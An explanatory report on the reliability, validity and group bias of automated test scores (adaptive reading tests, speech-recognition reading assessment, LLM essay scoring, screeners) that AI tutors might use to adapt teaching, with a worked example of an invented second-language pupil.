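# Validity and Bias When AI Tutors Adapt Teaching to Automated Psychometric Profiles

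## What a profile-driven tutor is, and what validity and bias mean

An AI tutor is software that teaches one student at a time by setting a question, reading the answer, and choosing what to explain or ask next. The idea is much older than chatbots. Early systems such as AutoTutor, which held conversations with students, worked well, but their builders had to write every explanation and feedback rule by hand. Large language models (LLMs) removed most of that work, and a developer can now create a fluent tutor with a single prompt. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), millions of students use systems like Khan Academy's Khanmigo.

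Some tutors also keep a profile of each student, which is a set of scores, estimates or labels. A profile may just list the fraction skills a child has mastered, or it may include things a school psychologist measures, such as memory, reasoning or verbal ability. A profile-driven tutor uses the profile to choose what to teach or how to teach it. An error in the profile can therefore lead to a lesson that doesn't suit the child, and there may be no teacher to notice.

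### From answers to teaching and back

The process begins with student data, which includes answers and often typed explanations, speech and the time taken over each question. Software turns the data into scores and combines them into a profile. Each score is meant to measure an attribute, called a construct, such as working memory or reading fluency. A decision rule then turns the profile into a teaching action, for example "simplify the text when the score is below 85". The student's work on the resulting material supplies the next round of data.

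Two designs illustrate this, though neither has been built. Hu's *Developing an AI-Based Psychometric System for Assessing Learning Difficulties* (March 2024) proposes starting with psychometric scales, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks. The results go into an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the input from that list. The list serves as the student's profile vector. Its numbers have no names, so a teacher who could dispute a working memory score of 97 would have little basis for disputing a third coordinate of 0.41. The system keeps the profile current through Bayesian tracking, which assigns a probability to each claim about the student and revises it when new evidence arrives.

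Watts, Xi and Suhan (2026), in *Integrating ETS Measurement Capabilities into AI Tutoring Systems*, describe the other design. They work at ETS (Educational Testing Service), a large American testing organisation, and drew up the design at a hackathon for STEPS, a Stanford tutor that coaches science and engineering undergraduates in problem solving. Their pipeline merges measures of how a student uses STEPS, results from diagnostic assessments, and the student's own reports into a learner profile. It then translates the numbers into written teaching instructions and adds them to the prompt of the language model that does the tutoring. The instructions set how much support to give and when to ask the student to reflect.

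So the decision rule in the STEPS design has two parts. The designers write the first part, which turns a score or a pattern of use into a sentence. The language model supplies the second, unwritten part whenever it interprets that sentence while tutoring a student. Watts and colleagues call STEPS a proposed design and report no trial with students.

### How common such tutors are

It depends heavily on what the profile contains.

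Adak and colleagues looked for the chain in 88 papers on LLM tutors, coding each paper for its parts. Most papers evaluated the quality of the teaching (77) and had an explicit teaching policy (62), but only 20 modelled the learner's state. Of those 20, 14 used the estimate to choose a later action. Only nine papers had the full path, with an estimate of the learner, an action that depended on it, an explicit policy, and a measured outcome. Nine is a generous count of complete chains, because the criterion did not require the outcome to feed back into the estimate. These figures describe one corpus of papers on conversational tutors, mostly from 2022 onward, and Adak and colleagues warn against reading them as prevalence in the world.

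Two older commercial products, MATHia, a mathematics tutor, and ALEKS, which covers mathematics among other subjects, track what a student has mastered. According to *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), MATHia uses Bayesian knowledge tracing, which estimates from a sequence of answers which skills the student has, and ALEKS uses Knowledge Space Theory, which maps which skills come before others. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) names IXL and i-Ready as other large platforms that use AI and psychometric methods to adapt their support. Newer chat-based tutors are weaker at tracking mastery because, according to *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), an LLM can respond sensibly in the moment but does not, by itself, build a persistent or reliable model of what one learner knows.

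All of these profiles describe current knowledge, not lasting traits. In *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics*, Borchers, Deininger and Pardos (2026) distinguish state-like constructs, which shift with the situation (what a student knows at the moment, whether she is bored), from trait-like ones, which stay fairly stable across time and settings (conscientiousness, general reasoning ability). They find that personalisation overwhelmingly targets states. They would like to see traits used more, but with validated measures and with pre-planned tests of whether a trait changes how well an intervention works.

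The research literature includes trait-based tutors. *A Prompt-Engineering Approach to Develop Scalable, Flexible, and Real-Time Hybrid Micro-Level Personalization* (2026) adds a student's learning preferences, as classified by the Felder-Silverman model, to the prompts of an LLM teaching assistant. It reports how the responses differ but does not show that students learn more. *PATS* (2026) matches teaching strategies to a student's personality and tests them in simulated conversations.

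Companies also sell cognitive profiles, but human educators read them. MindPrint sells an online cognitive assessment, and Otus' *From Scores to Strengths* (2026) advertises a link that brings MindPrint's results on reasoning, memory, executive functions and processing speed into a data platform for educators. EdTechReview reports a similar arrangement with Tutor Doctor, a franchise of human tutors, for students aged 8 to 21. The assessment takes about an hour at home, and the tutor can use the results the same day.

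CoSN, an American association for school technology leaders, gives a more worrying account in *Your AI Tutoring Vendor Is Building a Psych Profile of Every Student*. It describes AI tutors as assembling a psychological portrait of each student from hesitations, abandoned problems and mistakes, and adds that many platforms also take in personality inventories and socioeconomic data. That may be right about what vendors collect, but collecting data is several steps short of using a cognitive profile to choose lessons. The evidence for that use is mostly proposals and prototypes.

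An error about a trait can do more damage than an error about a state. If a tutor wrongly concludes that a child cannot add fractions, she gets some exercises she didn't need, and her correct answers soon correct the estimate. If it wrongly concludes that she has low verbal ability, the mistake can affect how it teaches her every subject that involves reading, and no single exercise is an obvious test of verbal ability.

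### A pupil and a cut-off

The running example is an invented ten-year-old pupil who is learning at school in her second language. Her tutor has given her four automated tests. Each result is given relative to norms, the scores of a reference population of children her age, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15.

| Test | Her score | Approximate percentile in the norm group |
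|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 82 | 12th |
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 104 | 61st |
| Working memory (holding and using information briefly) | 97 | 42nd |
| Processing speed | 85 | 16th |

The tutor has one decision rule, which is to simplify the text for any pupil whose verbal score is below 85. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the rule applies to about one child in six in the norm group. It applies to her because her score is three points below the cutoff.

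### Reliability: would she get 82 again?

Perhaps not. She might have guessed well or badly, or been tired, or met a set of words that happened to suit her. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of testing, handles this by treating an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*. The true score here means only the average she would get over endless repetitions of the same kind of test. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the variances add up:

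variance of *X* = variance of *T* + variance of *E*

Reliability is the share of the total that belongs to *T*, so it runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The share left over, 1 minus reliability, belongs to error. Taking the square root brings it back to the scale of the scores and gives the standard error of measurement:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose the verbal test has a reliability of 0.90. Its standard error is then 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points. A 95% band around a score of 82 extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 73 to about 91, so it includes the cut-off of 85. A child whose true score is exactly 82 would score 85 or above on a little over a quarter of sittings, and the tutor would then leave her text unchanged. With a reliability of 0.80, the standard error rises to 6.7 points.

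How good would the test have to be for a score of 82 to fall clearly below 85? For the 95% band to stop short of the cut-off, the standard error has to be about 1.5 points, which takes a reliability of roughly 0.99. Tests of ten-year-olds don't normally get there. The more practical conclusion is that a single cut-off treats 84 and 86 as different kinds of child when the test can't tell them apart. (The formula also gives an average over the whole scale. The error at one particular score may be larger or smaller.)

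The second, more serious limitation is that the formula covers only errors that average out over repeated testing. If the test's vocabulary puts second-language pupils at a disadvantage, it will do so every time they take it. Our pupil's scores would cluster around 82 and the test would look highly reliable, but 82 could still be an inaccurate measure of her verbal reasoning.

### Validity: what does 82 mean, and for what?

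Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use, according to the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Measurement specialists therefore consider the common question "Is this test valid?" poorly worded, because validity applies to the claims people make with the scores, not to the test itself.

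The pupil's score of 82 illustrates the difference. One could take it to mean that she currently understands less of the school's language than most children her age, that she reasons poorly with words, or that she will learn more from simplified text. Each claim needs different evidence. A sound vocabulary test might support the first. The second needs some reason to think that her reasoning, rather than her vocabulary in the school's language, held the score down. The tutor's rule relies on the third, which no amount of evidence about the test alone could settle because it is a claim about the effects of teaching.

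In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, gave the classic account of how such claims go wrong. He used "score" to mean any coding or summary of consistent behaviour, including qualitative ones. Under that definition, the principles of validity apply both to a knowledge-tracing estimate and to a sentence in a prompt such as "this student needs a lot of support", even if the developer calls the output an insight.

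Messick named two threats to validity and held that both affect every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test measures too little of the construct. For example, a verbal test in one language misses what a bilingual child can name, explain or argue in her other language. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the test also measures something else. Messick's examples include knowledge scores that are too low because pupils read poorly or have limited English. It can also raise scores, as when some children already know a reading passage. Messick described this contamination as excess *reliable* variance, so the reliability coefficient does not detect it.

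What counts as irrelevant is open to argument, and Messick called the matter tricky and contentious. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a standard. Similarly, the pupil's proficiency in the school's language is central if the construct is "can follow this textbook today", but a contaminant if it is "verbal reasoning". A reader can't tell from the label "verbal: 82" which construct the developer meant. The label also blurs the distinction between states and traits, because a child learning a language may improve a great deal in a year, while a verbal score suggests something more permanent.

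A practical way to keep track of all this comes from Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, who asks test developers to spell out the argument that leads from a performance to a decision and then to check each step. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to his framework, lists four inferences. Applied to the pupil they look like this:

| Inference | What has to hold for the pupil | How it could fail |
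|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from performance to score | The software marked her answers correctly | Speech recognition misheard her accent |
| Generalisation: from this score to test performance in general | Other questions of the same kind, on another day, would give about 82 | The test was short, or she was tired |
| Extrapolation: from the test to the real world | The score reflects how she copes with real lesson texts | The test used isolated words, while lessons come with pictures and context |
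| Implications: from score to decision | Pupils below 85 do better with simplified text | She would learn more from the full text with a glossary |

Each inference starts from the conclusion of the one before, so strong evidence in one row can't make up for a failure in another. The standard error calculated above applies only to the generalisation row. Developers tend to have the most data on the first two rows, but the decision rule depends on the fourth.

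Not everyone agrees that the fourth row belongs under validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the field has used one word for two incompatible concerns: how well the evidence supports the intended meaning of a score, and how well it supports a particular use. He would address each separately, with its own methods. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition. A purpose always frames the design of a test, she argues, so validation should be organised around particular uses. She faults Messick's well-known matrix, which separated interpretation from use and evidence from consequences, because it led people to treat separately things that, in her view, belong together.

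Cizek's distinction is helpful because a score can mean what its makers intend and still be a poor basis for some decision. For a profile-driven tutor, though, Shepard's view seems more useful. A psychologist's report may go unused, or a teacher may read it and disagree, but the tutor acts on a score within a fraction of a second. A developer who validated only the score's meaning would have left out the teaching decisions that affect the child. Both camps want evidence about what a score means and whether its use is justified, but they differ over what to call that evidence.

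### Bias, real differences and unfair use

Suppose pupils learning in a second language average 92 on the verbal test and everyone else averages 100. The test may be biased, but the gap alone doesn't show that it is.

Measurement bias means that pupils who are equal on the construct get systematically different scores because of the group they belong to. Suppose second-language pupils have exactly the same spread of verbal reasoning as the norm group, but the test scores each of them five points too low. If the tutor simplifies text for pupils who score below 85, it will do so for 16% of the norm group and 25% of the second-language pupils, although the two groups reason equally well. Random error would not produce such a gap between equal groups, because it raises scores as often as it lowers them.

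A real group difference is a gap that an accurate test would also find. Children who have spent two years in a language usually know fewer of its words than children who have spent ten, so an accurate vocabulary test would usually show a gap between them. Equal averages do not rule out bias, since a bias in one direction can hide a real difference in the other. To distinguish bias from a real difference, researchers have to compare pupils who match on the construct. This is how they check for measurement invariance, the property that a test relates to its construct in the same way in every group.

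Whether a score is biased also depends on the construct it is taken to measure. The pupil's 82 could be an unbiased measure of how well she understands the school's language but a biased measure of how well she reasons with words.

An accurate score can also be put to a bad use. Suppose the 82 correctly reflects her command of the language, and the tutor simplifies her science text, history text and word problems. If the simpler versions leave out the words she needs to learn, the tutor's decision rule holds her back. A better test would not help, because the fault is in the rule.

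Professional definitions do not always separate faults in a test from faults in how it is used. Warne (2014) quotes a definition from the professional standards under which bias arises when deficiencies in a test "or the manner in which it is used" give scores different meanings. In its international guidelines for fairness review, ETS defines fairness for test developers more narrowly, in terms of validity, and leaves aside whether scores are used fairly. That division is sensible when one organisation writes the test and a school or university decides what to do with the results. But the maker of a profile-driven tutor typically does both, so it cannot leave the fair use of scores to someone else.

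Messick's division of harms is more helpful for deciding who has to fix them. When a harmful consequence comes from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance, he treated it as a measurement problem for the people who validate the test to investigate. When it follows from a valid description of real differences, he treated it as a problem of social policy. If the pupil's 82 is too low because of the test's vocabulary, the remedy is a better test. If it is accurate, somebody still has to decide whether to give a child with weak command of the school's language easier texts or more help with the hard ones. That choice depends partly on evidence about learning and partly on what the school owes her.

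## How automated tests turn answers, speech and behaviour into scores

Schools have good reasons to let software produce scores like the pupil's 82. Many American schools look for struggling readers with the Fountas and Pinnell assessment, in which a trained teacher listens to one child at a time. *ROAR-CAT* (Ma, Richie-Halford and colleagues, 2025) reports that each session takes 20 to 30 minutes, so a class of 25 takes about ten hours. Software gives every child the same instructions and can test the whole class at once.

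Human markers are not perfectly consistent either. *Speech Enabled Reading Fluency Assessment*, a validation study of a Dutch reading test called SERDA, compared how two linguistics graduates transcribed the same three recordings of children reading. Their agreement on which words the children had misread was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The figure is rough because it comes from so few recordings.

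Cheap tests can also be given often. Averaging *n* scores with independent errors divides the standard error by √*n*. Ten sittings of the pupil's verbal test would cut its standard error from 4.7 points to about 1.5, enough to place an 82 clearly below the cut-off of 85. Few schools could afford ten sittings with an examiner. But averaging reduces only random error. If something lowers her score every time, the average will still be too low, and the tutor will give it more weight because its standard error is smaller.

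### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test picks each question in the light of the answers so far. Right and wrong answers go in, and an estimate of ability comes out, usually written θ. The method rests on item response theory, which puts a child's ability and a question's difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the distance between the two:

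P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if her ability is one unit (a logit) above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above.

The three-parameter model adds two features of the question. Discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing floor, *c*, is the chance that a child with very low ability answers correctly anyway:

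P = c + (1 − c) × e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

When *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, this model reduces to the Rasch model. ROAR-CAT, a silent online reading test developed at Stanford, uses a model between the two. A child sees a string of letters and decides whether it is a real English word. A guess is right half the time, so Ma and colleagues fix *c* at 0.5 and give every question the same discrimination.

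After each answer the software finds the θ that makes the answers so far most probable. It then looks for the unused question with the most information at that θ, meaning the one expected to narrow the estimate most. (ROAR-CAT first picks at random between real and invented words, so that children can't count on a pattern.) For a Rasch question, information is P(1 − P). It peaks at 0.25, when the child has an even chance. For a ROAR-CAT question it is

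((1 − P) / P) × ((P − 0.5) / 0.5)²

which peaks at only 0.09, when her chance is about 81%. A two-choice question is therefore worth, at best, about a third of one that nobody can guess.

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Seventy-five ideal ROAR-CAT questions would give a standard error of about 0.38 logits. Real question banks don't have enough ideal questions, but choosing well still helps. Among 472 pupils at five American schools for children with learning differences, Ma and colleagues found that the adaptive version reached a reliability of 0.9 in about 75 questions, compared with about 125 for the same questions in random order.

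A child's standard error is how far her estimate would typically be from her true θ, if the model is right about her. Unlike the single standard error of classical test theory, it varies from child to child. ROAR-CAT has mostly easy questions, so it measures strong readers less precisely than weak ones, which suits a test meant to find struggling readers.

Reliability, by contrast, depends on how much ability varies among the pupils tested. The pupils in that trial came from grades 1 to 8, and their abilities had a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits. A reliability of 0.9 then implies a standard error of about half a logit. In a single class with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the same error would reduce reliability to about 0.8. A developer can therefore truthfully quote 0.9 when selling a test to a school, even though the test may be less reliable within one class.

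The model assumes that a pupil is trying. Ma and colleagues removed 13 pupils for answering implausibly fast, eight of whom scored close to chance, and they suspect that rapid guessing during part of the test distorted a few other pupils' estimates. The model also assumes that the questions are as hard for the pupil as for the children whose answers were used to set the difficulty values. A pupil learning in her second language might sound out "garment" correctly but say it isn't a real word because she has never met it, so a test of word reading partly measures vocabulary.

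Ma and colleagues checked how stable the question difficulties were across schools. In a sample of 1,230 pupils from public schools with many low-income families, the difficulties correlated 0.85 with those from the original research volunteers, against an expected 0.96 if the groups had differed only by chance. The gap could reflect background or age, since the median pupil was 15 in one group and 10 in the other. The researchers dropped a few bad questions, including one that used "rackle" as an invented word, although it is a real word in Scotland. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the remaining differences favour one group, a problem called differential item functioning.

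An error in θ can directly affect what a student is taught. In *Making Evidence Actionable in Adaptive Learning* (Mehrabi, Morphew and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm assigned videos to 1,204 students on an introductory physics course. A three-parameter ability estimate helped set each student's range of difficulty, while a separate diagnostic model chose the concepts. A student whose ability estimate was too low could therefore get videos that covered the right concepts but were too easy.

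### Computerised cognitive tasks

Software that tests memory, reasoning and planning may record taps, drags, the order of moves and the time each takes, as well as answers. In the Tower of London, a planning task, a person moves coloured balls between pegs to match a target arrangement. *PsycAssist* (de Chiusole, Spinoso and colleagues, 2024) presents an adaptive computer version alongside a matrix-reasoning test, in which a person finds the missing piece of a visual pattern. The paper acknowledges that computerised Towers differ from the original both physically and conceptually. A child at a table can pick up a ball, hesitate and put it back, but on a touchscreen the same hesitation, or a slip of the finger, may count as a move.

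Speed scores are especially sensitive to the device, because the recorded time includes thinking, moving a finger and any lag in the hardware. Suppose children in the norm group vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds per question, and the pupil's old tablet adds 0.1 seconds. That lowers her score by a third of a standard deviation, or five points, so her processing speed of 85 should have been 90. The lag wouldn't lower her score if the norm group had used the same tablet. It is also impossible to tell from the recorded time alone whether a child thinks slowly or is being careful.

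Practice with the format also affects scores. De Chiusole and colleagues describe a "learning effect", in which people pick up strategies during the test and the score comes to reflect how quickly they learn them. Adaptive tests reduce this effect by asking fewer questions, but that doesn't help a child who has never seen such puzzles and is compared with children who play them on a phone. Psychologists often regard matrix puzzles as fairer across cultures than verbal tests, but that argument is based on the puzzles' content and hardly covers the effects of presenting them on a screen.

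The evidence for PsycAssist so far is about usability. Evaluators thought the tests suited their purpose, and test-takers found them a positive experience. Checking whether an examiner would have given the same scores requires a different study, in which the same children take both versions in random order and the researchers compare average scores as well as rankings. Rankings alone can mislead because the two versions could correlate almost perfectly even if every child scored five points lower on screen, and many more children would then fall below a cut-off of 85.

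In reading, scores from an earlier version of ROAR correlated 0.92 with scores from a Woodcock–Johnson test in which children read words aloud to an examiner. This is strong evidence that the two tests rank children similarly, but it doesn't show whether a particular cut-off would pick out the same children.

### Oral reading and speech recognition

A speech recogniser transcribes a recording of a child reading a known text, and a second program lines the transcript up with the text. *KIRA*, a reading screener from Berkeley (Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues, 2026), counts a word as correct if it appears in both. It counts a word that is only in the text as missing and a word that is only in the transcript as extra. When a missing word is next to an extra one, it counts the two as a single misread word.

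That procedure does not distinguish the child's mistakes from the recogniser's. If she correctly reads "house" but the recogniser transcribes "horse", the test counts a reading error. If she misreads "house" as "horse", the recogniser may still output "house" because it fits the sentence better, and the test misses her mistake.

Because of this second kind of failure, word error rate, the usual measure of recognisers, is a poor guide here. It is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) tested four recognisers on Dutch children. OpenAI's Whisper had the lowest word error rate, 9.8%, but flagged only 0.58 times as many reading errors as the children made. Another model, MMS-NL, had a rate of 21.0% and flagged 1.87 times as many. An earlier study, *Automatic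 Assessment of Oral Reading Accuracy for Reading Diagnostics* (2023), also concluded that a low word error rate need not mean accurate detection of reading errors.

Judged against human markers on 16,650 single-word readings, SERDA's software caught 93% of the children's errors (sensitivity) but accepted only 69% of the correct readings (specificity). Because most readings were correct, the software marked about 4,500 correct words wrong, while catching about 2,000 real errors. The balance was better on passages, where it caught 76% of errors and accepted 86% of correctly read words, but only 54% of the words it flagged were real errors.

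The reliability coefficients for these scores were all 0.96 or higher, even though the test disagreed with human markers about thousands of words. Some of the disagreement may come from human error, because the people marking single words tapped the errors they noticed and everything else counted as correct. According to the validation study, the scores are acceptable for everyday classroom feedback but should not be used immediately for high-stakes decisions.

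American results are similar. *How well can automated speech processing score early elementary student verbal responses* compared human listeners with Whisper and five pronunciation-scoring products on four tasks, with 100 children in kindergarten or first grade for each task. The software was far less accurate. *Evaluation of the consistency of a speech verification system with human raters* (Petscher, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested one of those products, SoapBox, with 429 kindergartners. SoapBox agreed with people less often when children had to blend separate sounds into a word than when they named pictures or read words.

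### Which children the recogniser gets wrong

Speech recognition is less accurate for young children than for adults. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* reports that the best systems have word error rates of about 5% for adults, 15 to 21% for children aged 6 to 10, and up to 35% for kindergartners. Training on children's voices helps a good deal. Dong and colleagues used it to cut KIRA's word error rate from 13.88% to 8.84%. Even so, if a recogniser makes nine errors in a hundred words and the child makes five, the recogniser's errors could obscure the child's. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes a tool for Bambara, a language of Mali, and reports nearly halving the word error rate for children under ten, from 56% to 29%. They remained the hardest group to recognise, and the classroom trials included only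 readers aged ten or over.

Dialect can lower a score in two ways. First, the recogniser may transcribe it badly. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites word error rates of 30 to 53% in earlier work, with more errors in sentences that had more features of the dialect. Most of those rates did not come from readings of a known text, which should be easier to transcribe. Second, the marking key may accept too few pronunciations. KIRA's word-reading test accepts only one pronunciation for 165 of its 170 words. If a child's family pronounces one of those words differently, the test would mark her wrong even with a perfect recogniser.

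KIRA's training may also favour standard pronunciation. The system learned to recognise individual speech sounds from labels that software generated from written transcripts, so the labels show how a word ought to sound. Dong and colleagues report a 23% error rate for speech sounds and plan to check this part of the system against expert labels. They give no results by dialect or first language.

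The evidence on second-language speakers is mixed. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that several groups of non-native speakers had significantly lower error rates than average in a dataset called Fair-speech, while men had far higher error rates than women. We therefore can't assume that the recogniser caused our pupil's low score, but this dataset isn't enough to rule it out. The recogniser has to be tested on children who share her first language, reading the kind of text she reads.

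Better transcription only partly solves the problem that automated tests pose for children who stutter. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) cut the word error rate for 91 people who stutter from 25.4% to 9.9%, but they were dictating or giving commands to a voice assistant. For children, *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* found substantial errors in every model it tested. *Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (Okocha, Grant and Liu, 2026) tested whether AI models could understand recordings of 22 children who stutter. It concluded that more disfluency made understanding worse, but its results are less clear. Accuracy rose from 54% in the least disfluent quarter of recordings to 57% and then 66% in the next two quarters, before falling to 53% in the most disfluent.

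KIRA's word-reading test looks for the cleanest stretch of sound in each attempt, so a child who says "th-th-the" can still get the mark. But many fluency tests count words read correctly per minute. A child who stutters and blocks on a word loses time even if the software transcribes her perfectly, so her speech difference is scored as weak reading.

*End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates for children with more severe autism-related behaviours, whether they were younger or older than eight.

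### Amira in New Mexico

Amira is a commercial tutor that listens to children read, so the same product both tests and teaches. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, published by LA School Report in September 2026, describes a New Mexico mother whose daughter stumbled over "usually". Amira had the girl repeat the word and spend time on its meaning, but her mother said she already knew the meaning and had failed to decode the word. One parent's account cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates that even perfect speech recognition would detect only that a child misread a word, not why.

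New Mexico requires schools to assess pupils from kindergarten to second grade with Amira three times a year. After parents objected to the storage of voice recordings, the state let districts use another assessment, and the schools in Las Cruces turned off recording and dropped the tutoring. Researchers at Stanford concluded that few pupils use AI tutors enough to benefit. Amira's chief executive told The 74 that no comparable programme has faced so many independent studies with such consistently positive results. Neither claim shows how accurately Amira marks a child's reading. Dong and colleagues complain that commercial systems of this kind do not disclose their recognition models, training methods or benchmark results.

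### Essays and written answers

A language model that marks writing takes the text, usually with a scoring guide, and returns a number. Researchers generally judge it against human marks, which also have gaps between groups of students. If human raters score second-language writers 0.40 standard deviations below their classmates and the model scores them 0.50 below, the model has widened the gap by 0.10. The other 0.40 may reflect a real difference in writing, bias in the raters, or both, and a model that matched the raters exactly would reproduce it.

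Few datasets allow even this comparison. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) found only two public ones with information about the writers' backgrounds. The larger, PERSUADE 2.0, has over 25,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. In *Cyborg Data* (2025), human raters of these essays often gave lower marks to English learners, pupils with disabilities and poorer pupils, and a language model gave them even lower marks. The model marked American Indian and Alaska Native pupils 0.106 standard deviations below the human raters, about 1.6 points on the pupil's scale. This gap is small, and the model gave every group lower marks than the human raters did, partly because it seldom gave the top mark. Only the part of a group's gap that exceeds this general difference counts as bias against that group.

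*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends a popular remedy, which is to mark a small set of essays by hand, measure how far the model's scores deviate from those marks, and correct for the difference. If the model scores essays 0.3 points too low on average but English learners' essays 0.5 points too low, adding 0.3 to every score still leaves English learners' scores 0.2 points too low. The correction therefore has to be checked for each group, and a small sample may not include enough pupils from each group to do so.

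The largest study of scoring by first language is Gayed (2026), *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. It tested a fine-tuned open model on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays by speakers of each of 11 first languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within the same band, the model scored writers with European first languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than writers whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The model moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. A tutor using these scores would be more likely to overlook a struggling writer whose first language was German or French than one whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

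Gayed leaves open whether the model is reacting to features of a writer's first language that the scoring guide doesn't cover, or whether the bands are so wide that the European writers really were better within each one. His tables give some support to the second explanation. Ranking the 11 languages by their share of essays in the high band produces almost the same order as ranking them by how favourably the model scores them (a rank correlation of about 0.96). Groups that write better overall will tend to write better within each band too, so even a fair marker would produce some gap. But a model that penalised common errors too heavily would produce a similar order. Only the raters' original scores could settle the question, and the public dataset doesn't include them.

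A model can often identify a writer's first language. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified writers by first-language background with 75 to 87% accuracy when it made a guess. In some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly. That doesn't prove that recognition caused the errors. Essays that reveal the writer's background probably contain more unusual English, which could affect both the guess and the score.

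### How accurate are the screeners?

Many of these scores first affect a child through screening. At least 29 American states and the District of Columbia required early screening as of 2025, according to NCME's *Comparing and Evaluating Universal Early Reading Screeners and Their Uses*. Some products also make teaching suggestions. EarlyBird, a dyslexia screener, uses SoapBox to score children's speech and gives teachers a customised plan, as THE Journal's *EarlyBird Dyslexia Screener and SoapBox Speech Recognition* (2022) reported.

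A screener's sensitivity should mean the share of children with a reading difficulty whom it flags, and its specificity the share of other children whom it does not flag. Recent studies mostly report something else. For comparison, the last row of the table covers a questionnaire for parents and other caregivers, from *Development and item selection of the language and dyslexia screening questionnaire*.

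| Test | Sample | Accuracy | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR-CAT (Ma and colleagues) | American grades 1 and 2 | Correlation with FastBridge oral reading: 0.89 (42 first-graders), 0.73 (109 second-graders). With Fountas and Pinnell: 0.75 (265) and 0.60 (241) | By grade |
| SERDA | Dutch grades 2 and 3 | Sensitivity 0.93 and specificity 0.69 for *words*. Agreement with pupils' levels on paper tests: 0.65 and 0.73 | Word accuracy pools all pupils |
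| SoapBox (Petscher and colleagues) | 429 American kindergartners | Agreement with human markers, lowest for blending sounds | Examines differences by race |
| KIRA (Dong and colleagues) | 3,027 recordings of children | Word error rate 8.84%; no test of screening decisions | None |
| Caregiver questionnaire | 149 children | Sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.69 for *children* with dyslexia or a language disorder | Monolingual and bilingual children: sensitivity above 0.80, specificity 0.69 or more |

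SERDA's 0.93 is high, but it measures how many misread words the software catches, not how many struggling children it would identify as a dyslexia screener. The questionnaire's figures do measure how well it identifies struggling children, with separate results for bilingual children, but it involves no automated scoring. Its figures may also be too high, because the researchers chose the questions using the same children from whom they calculated those figures.

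Even taken at face value, the accuracy figures for screeners mean many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 children have a difficulty. A screener with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.69 would flag 80 of them, along with 279 of the other 900. A teacher who looked again at all 359 could clear most of the 279, but an AI tutor that assigned simpler texts based on the flag alone would give them to all 359.

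## Whether a score means the same across languages, cultures and disabilities

The overall accuracy figures would be the same whether the 279 false alarms in that example fell evenly across a school or mostly on children who took the test in their second language. Researchers check for measurement invariance to find out whether a test works the same way in every group.

### The measurement model

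The usual model treats a child's score as a straight-line function of the construct:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

If zero on the construct stands for the average child, the intercept is the average child's expected score. The loading is the number of points the expected score rises when the construct rises by one unit. For the pupil's verbal test, the construct is verbal ability, measured in standard deviations from the norm group's average. If the reliability is 0.90 and the test measures nothing else consistently, the intercept is 100, the loading is about 14.2 (15 × √0.90) and the error has a standard deviation of about 4.7. A child one standard deviation below average in verbal ability would have an expected score of about 86.

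Groups can differ in any of these numbers. Suppose a speech recogniser rejects a tenth of the words that children with a particular accent read correctly. A child who reads 50 words a minute loses 5 of them and a child who reads 120 loses 12, so the loading is lower for that accent. If second-language pupils misunderstand one instruction and each loses the same few points, the intercept is lower and the loading doesn't change.

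Researchers usually look for such differences with multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They fit a model to several subtests in all the groups at once, then require one set of the model's parameters after another to be equal across groups. If the model fits the data much worse after a set is made equal, that set probably differs between groups.

| Level of invariance | What is equal across groups | What it permits one to compare |
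|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests belong to which construct | Only the general structure of the abilities |
| Metric | Loadings too | How strongly the construct goes with something else, such as progress in reading |
| Scalar | Intercepts too | Group averages, and children from different groups |
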